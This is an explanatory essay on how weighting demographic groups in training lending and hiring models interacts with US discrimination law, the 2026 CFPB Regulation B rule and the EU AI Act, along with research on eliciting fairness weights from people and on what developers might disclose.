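### Does training on group labels treat people unequally?

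If the bank trains a single model with uniform weights, it needs to know who is in B during training so that it can give errors on those people extra weight. The finished model doesn't use group membership, so two applicants with identical files get the same decision even if one is in A and the other in B.

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a policy that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough justification. Extra weight on B may reduce a disparate impact, but the bank could face a claim of disparate treatment because it adds the weight on the basis of group membership.

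Several legal scholars think that charge should often fail. Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the law is less of a barrier than many developers assume, because it doesn't forbid every use of race in building an algorithm. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), objects to starting from the assumption that taking race into account discriminates against white people. She argues that developers make many choices in building a model, and that nobody is entitled to the one that ignoring race would have produced. On this view, the 36 people in A who do worse on net under model 2 haven't lost anything they were entitled to.

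Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang are more pessimistic in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020). They expect courts to treat many fairness methods as affirmative action, and they note that the Supreme Court rejected fixed numerical weights for race in university admissions, whatever the purpose. They see more hope in government contracting cases, where courts allowed numerical remedies tied to evidence of the government's own past discrimination. A bank repairing its own wrongful refusals would resemble those cases more closely than a bank that only wanted to help a poorer group.

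The argument from identical files also weakens when other features reveal group membership. Zachary Lipton and colleagues (2018) studied methods that use the sensitive feature only in training. In one of their examples, a hiring model cannot see sex but can see hair length, which is irrelevant to the job. Training that tries to hire more women learns to favour long hair, which helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women. Group weights can have a similar effect, since a model that can guess who is in B may use the guess to reduce B's errors. (It may do some of this under proportional weights too.)

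### Hiring and lending in the United States

The main federal law on hiring is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to include it, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. The 1991 amendments also forbid employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex. An employer therefore can't safely leave the training unchanged and set cut-offs of 0.6 for group A and 0.3 for group B. It is less clear whether the ban covers training weights, because weights shape the test before anyone takes it.

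*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how the two kinds of liability can conflict. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Defenders of race-aware training, including Kim, reply that those candidates had already studied for and taken the exam, whereas changing a model before anyone applies doesn't upset any such expectations.

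The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the central law in lending. According to *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, people commonly read it as ruling out separate models for different groups. Age is a partial exception, because the Act lets lenders use it in statistically sound scoring systems.

Federal policy has turned against disparate impact since 2025. President Trump signed an executive order on 23 April 2025, and Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces the text. One stated purpose is to treat people as "individuals, not components of a particular race or group". The main instruction, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), is that all agencies should give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique from a civil rights coalition, lists the federal employment and consumer finance agencies among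 those affected. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves.

Lending rules have changed more. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that removed disparate impact from its regulation. The old version could prohibit a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by less harmful means.

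That test gave lenders a reason to look for better models, including by varying the weights. If the bank used model 1, a challenger could propose model 2, and the bank could answer that 144 errors are worse than 120. It would have no such answer to a model that was better for both groups. (Challenges usually concern who gets loans, so fewer errors in B would help the bank's case mainly if they also meant more approvals there.)

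The CFPB bases its change on the wording of the Act, which doesn't refer to effects as employment law does with the phrase "otherwise adversely affect". It also fears that lenders would balance outcomes by race to avoid being sued. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Some critics argued that intent is very hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. Others responded to the fear of balancing by saying that credit isn't zero-sum, since a loan to one person needn't prevent a loan to another. That is true of the number of loans, but less true of errors in a shared model, where improving accuracy for group B can reduce it for group A.

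The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs had sued in May, but they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the parties' written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. The position in December 2026 is therefore:

| Area | Main federal law | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
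|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Title VII | unlawful | in the statute, but a low priority for federal agencies |
| Housing and mortgages | Fair Housing Act | unlawful | recognised by the Supreme Court in 2015, but a low priority for federal agencies |
| Other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | unlawful | removed from the CFPB's rules, with a lawsuit pending |

Some state laws also recognise disparate impact, so many lenders still have to check for it. The CFPB's change to Regulation B had less immediate effect on federal supervision, because the agency had already stopped using disparate impact there, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes.

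The same rule limits special credit programmes, the most explicit way to favour a group. Creditors could previously set up these programmes for people who shared a protected trait and would otherwise probably have been refused credit or offered worse terms. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that creditors may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies.

Group weights also require group labels, which many lenders don't have. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about race, so some infer it from names and addresses. During the consultation, several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may continue to use such estimates to check their own compliance, but it declined to add that clarification. Even if lenders may lawfully use estimated race to check a model, that doesn't necessarily mean they may use it to train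 one.

### Sensitive data and bias correction in the European Union

In the European Union, a developer first needs permission to process group labels. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't on the list, so a bank can weight by them under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs a specific exception to weight by ethnicity.

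The AI Act of 2024 created an exception that allows providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new Article 4a extends the exception to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them as well as those that supply them.

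Providers of high-risk systems may process these data only when strictly necessary, meaning that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not suffice. They must limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for a clearly limited scope in a joint opinion in January 2026.

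The permission took effect well before the main duties. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that obligations on the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III were postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The phrase "correcting bias" fits some reasons for changing weights better than others. Raising group B's weight because the data contain too few of its members is clearly a correction. Raising it because B's members are poorer is harder to call one, since the model's errors about them may not be biased.

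Article 4a also covers only the use of the data. EU equality law governs whether the resulting model discriminates. It separates direct from indirect discrimination, roughly as American law separates disparate treatment from disparate impact, and it allows some measures to compensate for disadvantage. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for promotion where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions in favour of an individual man. Training weights are automatic, but they don't give any applicant a preference over another with the same file, so neither case settles whether they are lawful.

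### Are uniform weights legally safer?

No court appears to have decided whether group weights in training are unlawful, or whether uniform weights are safer than skewed ones. Proportional weights carry the least risk of disparate treatment because they give every person equal weight and require group labels only when the sample needs correcting.

One advantage of uniform weights over skewed ones is that the formula does not specify a group to favour. If A shrank to 10% of the population, its members would get the extra weight that B's members get now. The developer can say the aim is for the model to learn about every group. A memo that justified skewed weights by saying it was more important to treat B's members well would be much worse evidence in court. After its 2026 changes, the CFPB still treats neutral-looking criteria as unlawful if they stand in for protected traits and the lender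 intends to advantage or disadvantage people because of those traits.

Uniform weights still classify people by race or sex, and in this population they make an error in B count nine times as much as one in A. A skewed weight of 0.2 on B makes it count only 2.25 times as much. It would be strange for the law to prefer uniform weights, the larger departure from proportional weighting, because their name sounds more neutral. The skewed weight may also be easier to justify, since the developer can support it with evidence of harm, whereas a uniform weight depends on how many groups someone has defined. The label "uniform" therefore seems to offer little legal protection, and evidence for the size of the weight probably offers more.

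### Finding weights from choices between models

Most people can't say whether B's weight should be 0.2 or 0.3, but they may be able to say which of two models they prefer. A person who prefers model 2 to model 1 gives B a weight of more than 0.25. Another model, with risks of 0.18 in A and 0.12 in B, ties with model 2 at a weight of 0.4. If she prefers model 2 to this one as well, her weight lies between 0.25 and 0.4, and further choices narrow the range.

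This is the idea behind metric elicitation. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extend it to fairness between groups. They assume that a person judges models by

(1 − λ) × weighted overall errors + λ × weighted gaps between groups

and recover the unknown parts in three steps. They begin with pairs of models in which every group has the same error rates. The gaps are then zero, so the choices reveal only how bad each kind of error is. Next, they give some groups a trivial model that always predicts the same outcome and vary the error rates of the rest, which reveals how much each gap matters. A final search finds λ, the trade-off between errors and gaps.

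They tested the method on simulated respondents, with 100 randomly generated sets of preferences for each combination of two to five outcomes and two to five groups. The method's estimates were close to the true preferences. In a second test, they ranked 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets. Rankings based on the estimated preferences almost exactly matched those based on the true ones, and were closer to them than rankings based on standard measures such as accuracy.

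Real people would be harder to work with than the simulated respondents. By the paper's formula, a yes-or-no decision with two groups requires about 550 comparisons at the precision used in the tests, and one with five groups requires about 3,600. The simulated respondents' preferences also fitted the equation, which real people's may not. The equation ignores the direction of gaps between groups, so it can't represent someone who wants group B's errors to count for more even when B has the lower error rate. Direct questions about group weights would work better for that person.

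In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler version with ten people. Participants compared pairs of cancer tests, shown as flow charts and bar charts of results for 100 patients. A search used their choices to narrow down how much each person cared about finding cancers compared with avoiding false alarms. Each participant then made 15 more choices as a check.

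The weights predicted between 73% and 100% of those choices, and at least 87% for nine of the ten participants. The weights varied widely between participants. One participant's choices implied that a missed cancer was about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, while two others' choices implied that it was about 31 times as bad. Nobody could confidently state such a ratio when asked directly, which is a good reason to use comparisons. But Ali and colleagues had no alternative method to compare with, and some of the extra choices may have been easy to predict. All ten participants were graduates in their twenties, and the task involved no social groups.

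Comparing groups would add a problem with how errors are presented. Moving from model 1 to model 2 looks good in rates, because A's error rate rises by 4 percentage points while B's falls by 12, but bad in counts, because A gains 36 errors while B loses only 12. Participants shown only rates might give B a higher weight than participants shown only counts, so they should see both.

Some people may not want group weights at all, and researchers who ask them only how to weight groups A and B would not find this out. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without technical training chose between measures of fairness. Only two favoured a measure that compares groups, and many preferred measures concerned with individuals, such as whether similar people get similar results. The participants did not agree on a single measure.

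### Building a rule with the people affected

Participatory design gives people a larger role than a survey does. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to charities. Someone has to decide which charity gets each donation. Delivering to a nearby charity saves the volunteer time, but a more distant one may serve people in greater need.

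The participants were three employees, six donors, eight representatives of recipient organisations and six volunteers. Each helped to build a model of their own views, partly by choosing between possible recipients for a donation. When a new donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients and the system combines the rankings, much as in an election. Lee and colleagues report that taking part improved the perceived fairness of the process and the distribution of donations. Taking part also exposed inconsistencies in the organisation's earlier decisions.

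The system still needed group weights, this time for the participants. If each of the 23 people had one vote, the employees would have 13% of the total. If each of the four groups had the same weight, the employees would have 25%, and one employee would count as much as 2.7 recipients. Lee and colleagues let the participants decide how much say each group should have. That is better than leaving the decision to the researchers, but someone still has to decide how much each participant's answer counts in setting those weights.

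A method like this suits a small organisation whose members know its work. A bank with a million customers would have to choose a few of them to take part, as a developer does when picking a jury of annotators, and the outcome would depend on whom it chose.

### Can a majority set a minority's weight?

If the 1,000 people in A and B vote on B's weight, the result depends heavily on the rule for combining the votes. Suppose everyone votes selfishly in the one-number model, so A's members want B's weight to be 0 and B's members want it to be 1.

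| How the votes are combined | Weight on B | θ | Excess risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| majority (median vote) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| average over people | 0.1 | 1 | 81 |
| average over groups | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |

Majority rule gives B less than proportional weights do, because the model then ignores B's members completely. Averaging the votes over people reproduces the proportional weights, and averaging them over groups reproduces the uniform ones, so a vote among selfish people still requires a choice between those weightings. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, since someone who wanted a weight of 0.3 and expected a result of 0.1 would do best to vote for 1.

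People are often less selfish than this, and a developer can make selfish voting harder, for example by telling respondents only each group's size, circumstances and error rates, so that they don't know which group is theirs. This works only if they can't guess, and in a small town or a well-known dispute they often could.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) raises a stronger objection to relying on votes at all. It examines an algorithm for assigning students to schools and argues that adding up individual preferences isn't enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Members of B might want the bank to collect records of their rent payments, or to stop using the model for small loans, but they can't express either preference on a ballot that offers only weights between 0 and 1.

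The majority group, A, has a claim to be heard because its members bear most of the errors that extra weight on the minority group, B, creates. But A shouldn't be able to vote to remove B's protection. A reasonable compromise is to first set a ceiling on every group's error rate, with B's agreement, and then let everyone vote on the weights within that limit. If no model can meet the ceiling, that is a reason to reconsider using one. Discrimination law applies whatever the result of the vote.

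### What a developer should disclose

Few people will ever take part in choosing the weights, so the rest need enough information to challenge the choice. A figure such as "0.3 for group B" isn't enough. If the bank chose that weight and used it to pick between the two finished models, a useful disclosure might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Groups and source of labels | A and B, as applicants described themselves |
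| B's share of the data and of the people served | 10% of both |
| Group weights on A and B | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Weight per person in A and B | 0.78 and 3 |
| Reason | a wrong decision costs a member of B almost four times as much |
| Errors with proportional weights | 90 in A, 30 in B |
| Errors with the chosen weights | 126 in A, 18 in B |
| Who decided | the bank's credit committee, after a customer survey |
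| Next review | in one year, with new estimates of harm |

The two rows of errors matter most because they show which groups the choice of weights harms and which it helps. The bank should also report how uncertain those numbers are, whether the finished model uses group membership as an input and, for a large network, when training stopped. In the EU, the bank may have to delete the underlying ethnicity labels, but it can usually keep totals like these if the groups are too large for anyone to identify a person from them.

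American lenders have a strong reason not to publish their group weights or the reasons for them. A published table of racial group weights could become the main evidence in a disparate-treatment case, while a lender that never measured its errors by race has no such evidence to hand over. Regulators could reduce this incentive by promising not to treat a disclosed weight by itself as proof of unlawful intent, but the CFPB made no such promise in its 2026 rule.
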